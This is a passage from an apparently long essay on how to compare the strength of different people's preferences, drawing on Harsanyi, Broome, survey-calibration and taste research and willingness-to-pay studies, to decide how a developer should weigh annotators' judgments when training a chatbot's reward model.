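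Harsanyi's book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations* (1977) contains his main argument that V is the same for everyone. In a passage that Mongin quotes, he traced V's mathematical form to "the basic psychological laws governing people's choice behavior". Such laws can't determine a(R), because a(R) doesn't affect anyone's choices.

### What could narrow the scale

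The developer doesn't need a precise figure. If the upper formula gives k = 2, X keeps its lead as long as a(R) for Ana is more than three quarters of a(R) for Ben. In 1955 Harsanyi thought that statistical techniques might reduce the margins of error considerably if anyone needed more precise results. But more data on choices wouldn't reduce the margin of error in comparing a(R) for Ana and Ben, so the developer needs another kind of evidence.

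Parsimony counts against wilder functions, such as one in which people with green eyes feel everything a thousand times as strongly, but it can't settle the choice between X and Y. Suppose we assume that a(R) is the same for everyone unless we have a reason not to. If we hold it constant in the upper formula, it varies with curiosity in the lower one, and vice versa. The principle of unwarranted correlation has the same trouble. Under that principle, we shouldn't assume that a minute's reading bores Ben more than Ana, or that a fact pleases him less. But Ana will spend more minutes on a fact than Ben will, so we have to assume at least one of these differences.

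Knowing the mechanism behind a difference would help more. Suppose Ben is as curious as Ana but has poor eyesight, so reading tires him. A minute of reading is then a greater burden for him than for her, which favours the lower formula. If instead they read with equal ease and Ana is studying the subject, the upper formula is more plausible. Harsanyi seems to have had this kind of evidence in mind when he spoke of finding the differences responsible for a disagreement. It is better evidence than parsimony because a test of Ben's eyes could come out either way, and the result would bear on k.

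Harsanyi's argument still needs a bridging assumption, as evidence of a physiological mechanism would. We have to assume that bad eyesight only makes reading harder, and that two equally curious people get the same pleasure from a fact. Harsanyi made a similar assumption in an example about work and pay, where he treated people's dislike of labour and their enjoyment of income as independent. He admitted in a note to the 1955 paper that they probably aren't. People's enjoyment of income depends on how easily they earned it, and their attitude to work depends on how badly they need the money. A tired reader may likewise enjoy a fact less.

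Someone who has lived with both sets of traits could compare them directly. For example, a reader whose eyesight was once as poor as Ben's might have been willing to spend 0.6 minutes on a fact before an operation and 2 minutes, like Ana, after it. If she says that a minute of reading used to be more than three times as unpleasant and that facts please her as much as ever, her report supports the lower formula. If she says that reading feels no different but she has become far more curious, it supports the upper one. Harsanyi had discussed the reliability of such comparisons, before and after a change of taste, in a 1953–54 paper.

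Her testimony could rule out one of the formulas, which no choice by Ana or Ben could do. But she has to rely on memory, and she judges her old life with her new traits. Her case also concerns one change in one person, whereas Ana and Ben may differ in many ways, some of them inborn. To apply her answer to them, we have to assume that what is true of her feelings is true of theirs, which again relies on the principle of unwarranted differentiation.

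### Preferences about being someone else

The developer could also ask an observer whether she would rather be Ana with answer X or Ben with answer Y, taking on that person's tastes in each case. Economists call these extended preferences. If the observer can rank lotteries over such pairs and her rankings meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single scale covers every pair. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling Ana's part of the scale requires doubling Ben's too.

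Harsanyi used this device in what theorists call the Impartial Observer Theorem, an argument for utilitarianism. The observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and she must judge each person's position by the tastes of the person who holds it. If v is her scale and the society consists of Ana and Ben, she wants the model to give X when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v(X, \text{Ana}) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(X, \text{Ben}) > \tfrac{1}{2}v(Y, \text{Ana}) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(Y, \text{Ben})$$

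In Ben's units this comes to 2k > 3. Her preference therefore reveals whether her own k is above 1.5.

Such comparisons can be very demanding. Mongin cites Sen's example of a devout Muslim who eats pork and a devout Hindu who eats beef. The observer has to take on the convictions of each and decide which of them is worse off. Two observers might disagree and so have different exchange rates. Mongin shows that the theorem then gives a separate sum for each observer. Greaves notes that without an observer, utilities from each person's separate ranking give only a weighted sum with unspecified weights.

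Harsanyi needed everyone to have the same extended preferences, and he believed the causal approach guaranteed they would. If V is the same for everyone, any two observers who know enough psychology should agree.

### Causes of preference and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and the conditions British academics had to put up with, than a financial adviser with an adviser's character and conditions. He expects a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. Broome prefers the academic's life because he values knowledge, though he knows he wouldn't value it as he does now if he were an adviser.

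The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed removing such disagreements by adding whatever explains the difference between two people's preferences to the options they are comparing. Their preferences over these enlarged options would then have to be identical. Arrow similarly suggested counting the ability to enjoy wine as one of the goods a person can have, along with the wine. Broome replies that a trait still influences people when they consider it as an option. His position as an academic gave him his values, and he still has them when he compares the two lives.

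He thinks the mistake is easy to make because a formula can contain causes and options side by side. Suppose that people care about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and that comfort matters more to them as their age, t, increases:

$$U = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

The formula represents how age affects the preference between comfort and excitement, but it contains no information about whether anyone would like to be older. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, its value rises from 3.79 at age 25 to 3.89 at 50, as if people enjoyed getting older. Multiplied by 100/t, the formula still represents the same preferences at every age, and the same influence of age on them, but its value falls from 15.2 at 25 to 7.8 at 50.

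Under Broome's general rule, we may replace U with any function of U and the causes, as long as it rises with U. Replacing V with a(R)V + b(R) is the special case that also preserves every choice among lotteries. His objection therefore applies both to Harsanyi's claim that observers will agree and to any attempt to infer k from a formula that fits people's choices.

Broome finds another argument for agreement mixed up with the causal one in Harsanyi's book. If you took on all of Ana's traits, nothing of your own personality would remain, so being Ana with answer X would be exactly as good for you as for anyone else. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

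Broome accepts this up to the last step. He denies that one life is better than another because some third person prefers it. Rational, well-informed people may instead tend to prefer the life that is better, but he doubts that this would make them agree either. The adviser who values an opulent life may not be mistaken, and Broome doubts that there is a fact about whose life is better. He suspects that Harsanyi and Arrow implicitly assume that a good life consists of one thing, such as happiness or satisfaction, and that each life contains a definite amount of it.

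### Comparing amounts of satisfaction

Mongin's analysis suggests that a defender of Harsanyi should give up the claim that informed observers would all have the same preferences about being a person with given traits in a given position. Harsanyi also claimed that these observers would all calculate the same utility for that person, but Mongin argues that identical preferences don't follow from this. He alters a fable by La Fontaine so that a rich, worried banker wishes he were poor and lighthearted, while a poor, lighthearted shoemaker wishes he were rich and worried. The two could agree exactly on how satisfied each of them is and still want to trade places. Mongin observes that Harsanyi's actual arguments for uniformity are about amounts of utility, but that Harsanyi treats their conclusion as if it were about preferences.

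Without uniform preferences, the Impartial Observer Theorem doesn't yield a single utilitarian sum for everyone. Mongin offers a version in which each observer has her own probabilities of turning out to be each person. These probabilities determine the weights in her sum, but the weights are usually unequal and vary between observers. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013) proposes letting the observer choose the probability of becoming each person, and derives both unit and level comparisons from these choices. But the choices are also extended preferences, and Broome and the financial adviser might choose differently.

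The developer doesn't need the theorem, because she wants to know whether Ana gains more than Ben loses, not whether she herself would rather be Ana. Broome's objection is also much weaker if V measures a real quantity of satisfaction. He showed that many functions represent the same preferences and the same causes, but they don't all represent the same amounts of satisfaction, so at most one of the two formulas about facts and minutes can be correct. This is the best reply on Harsanyi's behalf. It makes k a matter of fact, but a(R) still has to be found.

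It also requires someone to say what the quantity is. Mongin thinks well-being is the most promising candidate. Whether Ana is better off than Ben isn't about what any observer prefers, so people who agreed on what causes well-being could agree on the answer. They would still have to show that well-being has a numerical scale, and they couldn't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to do so, because it is about preferences.

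In his later paper, Harsanyi considers a more psychological definition of utility, based on a person's general feeling of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with life as a whole. He calls the level of this feeling an empirical variable, accessible in principle to introspection. That would make people's own reports relevant to a(R), although one answer from a chatbot would hardly change anyone's satisfaction with her whole life. But Harsanyi prefers to define utility by the satisfaction a person would feel if she were well informed and her preferences took account of all the relevant facts, and he acknowledges that introspection gives nobody direct access to that.

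## What people report about the strength of their preferences

If people can observe their own satisfaction, as Harsanyi thought, the developer can ask them about it. Suppose she has Ana and Ben rate the two answers from 0 to 100. Ana gives X 60 and Y 40, while Ben gives X 60 and Y 90. Ben's gap of 30 points is larger than Ana's gap of 20, so Y wins if a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for both.

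According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists largely gave up measuring or comparing feelings for decades after "utility" came to mean preference rather than happiness, and regained interest only in the 1970s. Surveys of happiness are now common, but one reason to distrust them, according to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), is that one person's "6 out of 10" may not mean the same as another's.

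### How a feeling becomes a number

When a person rates something, she uses her own rule to turn the strength of her feeling into a number. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) follows the economist Andrew Oswald in calling this rule a reporting function. If we knew Ana's rule, we could work back from her rating of 60 to how strongly she felt. But to discover the rule, we would have to compare her ratings with her feelings, and we only have the ratings.

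Comparisons can be badly distorted when people use different rules to answer the same question. Lecture slides called *Anchoring Vignettes* (2012) quote Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy in India and also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of reported illness. States with low life expectancy and poor medical facilities, such as Bihar, had the lowest rates of reported illness. This is probably because people with better schooling and medical care notice more illnesses and expect to be free of them, not because people in Bihar were healthier.

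One way around the problem is to have people rate the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben rate how dark three grey circles are. Ben gives them 20, 50 and 80, and Ana gives them 35, 50 and 65. Because they saw the same circles, we attribute the difference to how they use the scale. Each of Ana's ratings equals 25 plus half of Ben's. If she rates answers the same way, her 60 would be a 70 on Ben's scale and her 40 would be a 30. Her gap is then 40 points against his 30, so X wins. The exchange rate k has risen from 1 to 2, because each of her units now corresponds to 20 points, while each of his still corresponds to 10.

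The methods below differ mainly in what they use as the shared item.

### Anchoring vignettes

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked respondents to rate themselves and imaginary people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. One question asked how much say the respondent had in getting the government to address issues that interested her, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents. When King and colleagues placed each respondent's answer relative to her own ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed.

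Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, applied the method to health in six countries, including China, Turkey and Sri Lanka. Of the 3,012 people who rated their own health, 406 also rated vignettes. Harvard IQSS's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives an example from this line of research, in which Mary jogs 4 km twice a week and has no trouble walking. Two women might both report mild difficulty in getting about, but one says that Mary has mild difficulty too and the other says that Mary has none. Although they gave identical answers about themselves, the first woman has rated her mobility as equal to a regular jogger's and the second has rated hers as worse.

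In this form the method only ranks people. It shows that one woman is level with Mary and the other is below her, but not how far below. This helps to compare levels between people, while the developer needs to compare gaps between levels. Two exact matches of level would be enough to compare units, by Harsanyi's argument, but a five-point scale is too coarse to establish an exact match.

The method also assumes that everyone pictures the same situation when reading a vignette, apart from random error, and that each person rates the imaginary people by the standard she applies to herself. The economist Angus Deaton objected that respondents may differ in how much they empathise with the person described, and may fill in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues examined this by comparing two surveys. In the main survey, they told respondents to imagine their own lives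 with a few details changed. In a follow-up, they left out that instruction and asked respondents to rate situations in other people's lives. The vignette ratings were related to people's own well-being almost equally closely in both surveys, which suggests that the instructions made little difference to how people filled in missing details.

Correcting ratings with vignettes about chatbots could also remove real differences in how strongly people feel, which are what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a vignette describes an answer that gets a date wrong, and Ana rates the annoyance at 30 and Ben at 60. Ben may use more of the scale, or mistakes may annoy him more, but the correction attributes the whole difference to how they use the scale. The developer could instead describe how strongly somebody feels, for example by saying that the mistake kept a reader awake all night. But then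 Ana and Ben would have to agree on how annoyed a person must be to lose a night's sleep, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues call a question a calibration question if its true answer should be the same for everyone. They asked 18 of these. Half used pictures, so respondents didn't have to imagine anyone's life. Respondents rated the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on a fictional continent. The other half were vignettes about memory, access to information and freedom from crime. Respondents answered all 18 on the same 0–100 slider that they used for 33 questions about their own well-being. They were American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Of the 5,970 who finished, 3,358 passed the quality checks.

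Apart from random error, each person's ratings were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's:

$$r_i = a_i + \beta_i w$$

Here r_i is person i's rating of something and w is the average rating that the whole sample would give it. A higher a_i moves all her ratings up, and a higher β_i, which the paper calls her stretcher, spreads them out. For two answers, the gap is

$$r_i(X) - r_i(Y) = \beta_i\,[w(X) - w(Y)]$$

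Adding up people's preferences requires only each person's stretcher, because a_i cancels. Telling which of two people is more satisfied also requires a_i.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of the stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average respondent would report a difference as 20 points, someone at the bottom of that range would report it as 8 and someone at the top as 32. Age, income, education and the other background variables explained only 14 per cent of the variation, so the developer couldn't correct Ana's ratings by looking up her demographic group.

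She couldn't correct them very accurately with the 18 questions either. Suppose the questions give estimated stretchers of 0.7 for Ana and 1.4 for Ben. On the average respondent's scale, Ana's gap is then 20/0.7, or about 29 points, and Ben's is 30/1.4, or about 21. X wins as long as Ana's stretcher is less than two thirds of Ben's, which here is 0.93. Ana's estimate is 0.23 below that. But the typical standard error of one person's stretcher was 0.27, which makes the standard error of this margin about 0.32, so the result favours X by less than one standard error. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against making corrections for individuals, and they estimate averages and other statistics for groups instead.

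Asking each annotator more questions would reduce the error. Nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretchers persisted when people took a second survey, typically seven weeks later, so the developer could spread the questions over an annotator's first few weeks of work.

More questions wouldn't help, however, if people stretch their ratings of feelings differently from their ratings of circles. People whose picture ratings were more spread out also tended to give more spread-out ratings of their well-being, but the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation between vignette and well-being ratings was higher, at 0.46, though some of that may come from people thinking of their own lives when they rated the vignettes. Across all the topics, about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to every kind of question. Pictures are easier to trust as shared items, but picture ratings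 don't capture any habits that people have only when rating feelings.

Benjamin and colleagues could check the correction where a physical measure existed. They asked people for their height in ordinary units and as a rating from 0 to 100, and the two answers agreed better after the correction. In a review for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), the economist Caspar Kaiser called the work a "major methodological innovation" but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

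Linear rescaling can't correct everyone's ratings. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few prominent values on a scale, such as its ends and its middle, and found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. Someone who used only 0, 50 and 100 would have to report a gap of 30 as either 0 or 50, and no rescaling could recover the original gap.

The harder problem is that the same rating can refer to different strengths of feeling. The top of the slider meant "highest level possible". For the darkness of a circle, that is black for both Ana and Ben, but for satisfaction, each may take it to mean the most satisfied he or she could ever be. If Ben feels everything twice as strongly as Ana, they could rate every circle identically and both rate an answer at 80, and his satisfaction would still be twice hers. Calibration questions correct for how people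 use numbers, so they can rule out a value of k that depends on Ana's cautious use of the slider, but they can't detect a difference that affects all of someone's feelings.

### Matching taste to sound

Taste researchers had the same problem with people whose tongues really do differ. Some people find a chemical called PROP extremely bitter, and others barely taste it. *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) describes how the field learned to compare what different people taste.

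The usual method asked people to give something twice as sweet a number twice as large. The resulting numbers can be compared only within one person. In Bartoshuk's example, one taster gives glucose and sucrose 50 and 100, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.6, but the second taster may still experience the more intense sweetness. Rescaling everyone's numbers to a common range makes them easier to average but doesn't show who tastes more sweetness.

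In magnitude matching, people rate tastes and a sensation from a different sense, such as the loudness of tones, on one scale of intensity. The researcher then expresses each taste relative to the tones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* reports an experiment in which supertasters, the people to whom PROP tastes most bitter, gave a Coke the same sweetness rating as other people did. But the supertasters matched its sweetness to a 90-decibel sound, while the others matched it to an 80-decibel sound. Most listeners hear an increase of ten decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the Coke tasted much sweeter to the supertasters despite the equal ratings.

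The method works even if people hear differently, as long as hearing isn't systematically related to taste, because the differences then average out within each group. It can therefore compare supertasters as a group with other people, but it can't compare Ana with Ben, since one of them may just have sharper hearing.

The choice of standard matters too. Bartoshuk's laboratory first used the saltiness of ordinary salt, believing it was unrelated to how people taste PROP. Later experiments that used tones as a second standard showed that salt tastes stronger to supertasters, so the earlier results had probably understated how much people differ.

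They also tried a scale that ends at the "strongest imaginable" sensation of any kind. Comparing groups on this scale requires assuming that its top means the same intensity, on average, to each group. When 97 people rated paper soaked in PROP, over half put its bitterness above "very strong", the highest rating on an older nine-point scale. The new scale and the tones showed similar differences between groups. Bartoshuk argues that this makes both methods more credible, because they make different assumptions. That is reasonable, but both sets of assumptions could be wrong at once. If supertasters felt everything more strongly, tones would sound louder to them and their strongest imaginable sensation would be stronger too. Neither method would detect this general difference, as Jevons would have expected.

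For taste, a known biological cause makes it less worrying that people may use rating scales differently. Garneau, Nuessle and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing taste research*, tested 394 visitors to a museum in Denver. Variants of a gene for a bitter-taste receptor strongly predicted how bitter people rated the compound PROP. A model that also included age and sex explained about half of the variation in ratings. It would be strange if a taste-receptor gene affected how people use rating scales, so the higher ratings very probably reflect a stronger taste. The result could easily have been different, and it helps compare the strength of taste between two groups of people.

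Another proposed check did worse. Bartoshuk had suggested judging scales by how well the ratings matched the number of fungiform papillae, small structures on the tongue that contain taste buds. In Garneau and colleagues' sample, the density of papillae explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in rated bitterness. However, a smaller study, *Electrophysiological Responses from the Human Tongue to the Six Taste Qualities*, found a higher density in supertasters, so the link remains uncertain.

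Researchers have extended the method to liking, which is closer to what the developer needs. In *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, 200 people rated foods on a scale whose ends were the strongest imaginable liking and disliking of any kind. This allows valid comparisons of how much groups like food, as long as people's most extreme likes and dislikes have nothing to do with food. An annotator's most extreme likes presumably have nothing to do with chatbots either. But on a scale that has room for experiences like the birth of a child, answers X and Y would both be very close to neutral, and the gap between them might be too small to measure.

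### Happiness scales and what people do next

Even if Ana and Ben used a rating scale in exactly the same way, the developer might be unable to add their ratings, because she wouldn't know whether the step from 40 to 60 stands for the same increase in feeling as the step from 60 to 80. Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* how much trouble this causes for surveys with answers such as "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy.

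Suppose two groups of annotators label an answer bad, fair or good. Half of the first group say bad and half say good, while everyone in the second group says fair. If bad is worth 0, fair 1 and good 2, the groups are equally satisfied on average. If good is worth 3 instead, the first group is more satisfied, at 1.5 against 1. If good is worth 1.5, the second group is more satisfied, at 1 against 0.75. The labels are in the same order each time, and we can't tell from the survey which values are right.

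Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang point out that this doesn't determine which group is happier on average unless the two curves have exactly the same spread. Let h be happiness on such a curve, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and suppose that the true strength of the feeling is e^h. The average strength is then

$$E[e^{h}] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

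If the first group has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the second has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the second group is happier on the original curve. But the order reverses when we compare average strengths, which are 1.65 for the first group and 1.53 for the second. Everyone keeps the same rank and would still choose the same label. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, an empirical supplement, re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effect of marriage on happiness and the claim that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime. None of them followed from the survey answers without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

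In a 2015 presentation, Bond and Lang stressed that the problem remains even if everyone has the same reporting function. Vignettes and calibration questions therefore can't solve it on their own. When people use a scale identically, their answers have level comparability, but summing them requires unit comparability.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that such ratings predict behaviour surprisingly well, although they agree that the ratings are "made-up" numbers on a scale that does not exist. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries over four decades. A single rating predicted what they call get-me-out-of-here actions, such as quitting a job, leaving a partner or moving to another neighbourhood, better than a set of economic and social variables did. People with lower ratings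 were more likely to leave, and the relationship was fairly close to a straight line. Among people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7, for instance, only 10 per cent quit, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

The straight-line relationship between reported satisfaction and quitting is a partial answer to Bond and Lang. If each extra point of reported satisfaction lowers the chance of quitting by the same amount, the simplest explanation is that the points are equal steps in feeling. This assumes that the chance of quitting also falls in a straight line as felt satisfaction rises. If people bunch their feelings together at the top of the scale and their chance of quitting curves in the opposite direction, the two curves could cancel out and produce a straight line even though the steps are unequal. There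 is no particular reason to expect that, so the finding makes equal steps more plausible but doesn't establish them.

Kaiser and Oswald's data are much weaker evidence about how the size of one person's steps on the rating scale compares with another's. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their jobs 2 out of 7, and both quit. Quitting is a choice, so by Jevons's argument Ben would quit at the same point even if he felt everything twice as strongly as Ana. He would also still give his job a 2 if he rates it relative to the best and worst he can imagine feeling. In that case, the data would look the same no matter how strongly Ben felt things compared with Ana.

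Their result also tells us something about differences between people. If people used the seven points in very different ways, one worker's 2 would mean despair and another's mild boredom, and ratings would be poor predictors of who leaves across a large population. The predictions are good enough to rule out the view that everybody's scale is arbitrary. People seem to share a link between the number they give and how close they are to leaving. To get a value for k from that link, we would have to assume that people who are equally likely to leave feel equally strongly. That is doubtful even for jobs, since a worker with savings can quit a job that a poorer worker hates just as much but can't afford to lose.

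### Ratings in feedback data

Some developers already ask annotators how strong their preferences are. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, annotators not only chose the better of two answers but also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or only negligibly better. Meta used these labels to set a margin, m, in the quantity that the reward model learns to minimise:

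$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y) - m)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin, m, subtracted from the preferred answer X's score lead over the other answer, Y. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the reward model has to score X three points above Y to get the same penalty as for a tie with no margin. Stronger labels therefore push the scores further apart.

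If Ana saves "significantly better" for extreme cases and Ben uses it freely, Ben moves the scores more, even when their preferences are equally strong. Bartoshuk noted that "strong" suggests a more intense experience in "strong pain" than in "strong coffee". "Significantly better" may likewise mean different things when applied to medical advice and to a joke. An annotator who knows that stronger labels count for more also has a reason to exaggerate.

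Newer datasets differ in whether they record strength. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, has more than 40,000 comparisons with grades from "slightly better" to "much better". Community Alignment, which Meta researchers released the same year, is several times larger, but its annotators only picked their favourite from a set of answers.

PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, has finer ratings. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. But they wrote their own prompts, so they mostly rated different answers. If one participant's ratings run from 40 to 60 and another's from 10 to 95, the second may use more of the scale, may have received a more uneven set of answers, or may care more about the differences between answers. Normalising each person's ratings to the same spread removes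 all three differences, though only the first is an error. Benjamin and colleagues make the same objection to standardising survey answers.

Having everybody rate the same answers would rule out the second explanation but not the third, because Ana and Ben may like the same answer to different degrees. Having them rate pictures of grey circles would isolate the first, at least for rating habits that carry over from circles to answers. This would also be cheap, since Benjamin and colleagues' whole survey typically took 36 minutes and paid $4.50.

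Their results may also be a rough guide to how much annotators differ, since researchers often hire Mechanical Turk workers to label data for AI. If annotators' stretchers also range from 0.4 to 1.6, then adding up raw ratings makes the same gap on a common scale count four times as much for someone at the top of that range as for someone at the bottom.

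## What people will pay, risk or give up

An annotator can move a slider from 60 to 90 without giving anything up. She has more reason not to exaggerate if she must sacrifice something for the better answer, such as money, safety, or votes she could have used on another question. The developer can learn from these sacrifices how much of one thing a person would trade for another. But by Jevons's argument, someone whose feelings were all twice as strong would make the same trades. We can therefore work out k from the size of a sacrifice only if we also know how much the thing sacrificed matters to each person.

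### Payments and income

Suppose Ana earns $20,000 a year and would pay up to $10 for the model to give X. Ben earns $160,000 and would pay up to $60 for Y. These maximum amounts are their willingness to pay. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them, Ben's preference is six times as strong as Ana's, k is 0.25, and Y wins.

But $10 is a larger share of Ana's income than $60 is of Ben's. A common way to correct for this is to assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income:

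$$U = c \log y$$

Here y is income and c is a positive constant. An extra dollar is worth c/y, so a small payment w is worth about cw/y to the person paying it. If c is the same for both, Ana's payment represents a preference of 10c/20,000 = 0.0005c and Ben's 60c/160,000 = 0.000375c. The ratio of strengths is 4 to 3 in favour of X, and k is 2.

The correction makes two assumptions, and the developer can test only one of them, the shape of the curve. She can offer each person a choice between a guaranteed income and a coin toss between $20,000 and $80,000. A guaranteed $40,000 is as good as the coin toss if the curve is logarithmic, but it takes $45,000 if utility rises with the square root of income. The answers could support either curve, which matters because the square-root curve favours Y.

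No such question can test whether c is the same for Ana and Ben, because doubling Ben's c would change none of his choices. Assuming that c is equal for both is therefore an interpersonal comparison, of the kind Robbins accepted only as a convention.

| Assumption | Ana's strength to Ben's | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar is worth the same to both | 1 to 6 | 0.25 | Y |
| Square-root curve, the same for both | 1 to 2.1 | 0.7 | Y |
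| Logarithmic curve, the same for both | 4 to 3 | 2 | X |
| Logarithmic curve, with c twice as large for Ben | 2 to 3 | 1 | Y |

Income is also only a rough guide to how much a dollar matters to someone. Ana may be a student with rich parents, and Ben may be supporting six relatives.

Some economists would not correct the dollar amounts. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a blog post about a referendum on a street light, says there are excellent reasons to treat willingness to pay as the right measure of how much people care. A familiar argument from welfare economics is that Ben could compensate Ana. If he pays her $30 and the model gives Y, he pays half of what Y is worth to him, and she receives three times what she would have paid for X. Both would probably prefer this to getting X with no payment, whatever the value of k.

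This is a good argument when Ben actually pays. A developer who trains a model on annotators' figures normally moves no money between them, so Ana gets the answer she likes less and nothing in return. A defender could reply that she will win on other questions and everyone will gain in the long run, but she will keep losing if Ben offers more on most questions because he is richer.

### Payments as a measure of one developer's preference

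Whitfill and Slocum collected payment figures because they thought choices alone give a developer too little information. They proved that no training method that uses only choices between pairs of answers can always find the model a developer likes best. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives better medical advice and the second tells a better joke. One developer cares more about the advice and another cares more about the joke, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. Their choices between answers are therefore identical, so any method that uses only those choices will pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

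The missing information is again an exchange rate, this time between medical advice and jokes for one person. A single developer can supply it, for example by saying how much she would pay for each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum proved that, with enough payment figures, their method would always find her preferred model. The proof assumes that each dollar is worth the same to her however many she has already spent. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) cites a laboratory experiment by Castillo and Freer that gives some support to this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a dollar could be worth more or less to someone else than it is to her.

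Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 payment figures from five annotators, who were undergraduates and freelancers. For some pairs of answers, the annotators used a reference improvement worth 1, instead of money, to measure how much better one answer was than the other. One annotator gave a value of 6.34 to a proper explanation of data structures over a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 to a slightly fuller definition of the nuclear family. The annotators said that stating a figure took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer.

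In their most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could say which model she preferred overall. They compared a common training method that learns from choices between answers with a version of it that learns from payments. Over 401 cases, the payment method favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative 90.27 per cent of the time, against 83.29 per cent for the choice method. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method did so 91.67 per cent of the time and the choice method 33.33 per cent. This is good evidence that stated payments contain information about preference intensity that choices lack. The margin may be somewhat inflated, because they had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising.

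They also compared how well the two methods predicted payments for pairs that neither had seen in training. The squared error was 55.92 per cent smaller for the method trained on payments. This shows that the payment figures weren't pure noise, but the result is weaker than it sounds, because only that method had learned from payments.

The two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often when used to train a chatbot on the real payment data, at 51.1 per cent for choices and 51.6 per cent for payments. Giving more weight to pairs with higher payments widened the difference, to 52.8 per cent for choices and 56.7 per cent for payments. The payment method did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. It prioritises pairs with larger payments, so people who give larger figures have more influence on the result.

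Dividing each annotator's figures by their standard deviation deals with this if, like Whitfill and Slocum, one wants only the developer's preference. The five annotators are then all measuring the same thing. If they differ only in how large their figures run, rescaling loses no information, just as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius loses none. They do need to see similar mixtures of answers, because someone who sees more serious mistakes should give more widely spread figures. In the training data, each pair had only one annotator.

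A sum over people is different, because one person's payments may be larger than another's if she cares more. Suppose Ana's payments over many pairs have a standard deviation of $5 and Ben's $40. Dividing by these turns her $10 into 2 and his $60 into 1.5, so X wins by 4 to 3. The logarithmic correction gives the same result, because Ben's payments are eight times as spread out as Ana's and his income is eight times hers. If his income explains the spread, the division has corrected for it without anyone having to ask what he earns. But suppose Ben earns $20,000, like Ana, and cares much more than she does about chatbots' answers. If a dollar means the same to both, his $60 then represents a preference six times as strong as hers, but the division still gives X.

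Whitfill and Slocum checked for problems in combining annotators by looking at the distribution of everyone's rescaled figures. They took its single peak and few extreme values as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. But this check doesn't support adding the figures up across people. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every annotator the same spread, so the distribution would have looked the same if one of them had cared ten times as much as the others.

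Several annotators judged the same small set of pairs, and their agreement was about 67 per cent. If the aim is to measure one developer's preference, a disagreement means that at least one annotator made a mistake. If the aim is to add up the annotators' own preferences, they may all be right about what they want, and k matters for the pairs on which they disagree.

### Stated and real payments

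The annotators never had to pay any money. Whitfill and Slocum say that ideally they would sometimes have taken the payment and supplied the answer, but that this is hard to arrange with language models. To support their claim that stated and real payments don't differ much, they cite a review of 28 experimental studies. The median ratio of stated to real payment in that review was 1.35, though a few ratios were far higher.

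Other reviews found larger gaps. Economists call the gap hypothetical bias and measure it by dividing the stated payment by the real one, as in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports an average ratio of 3.2 across 159 comparisons from 50 papers, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pools 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

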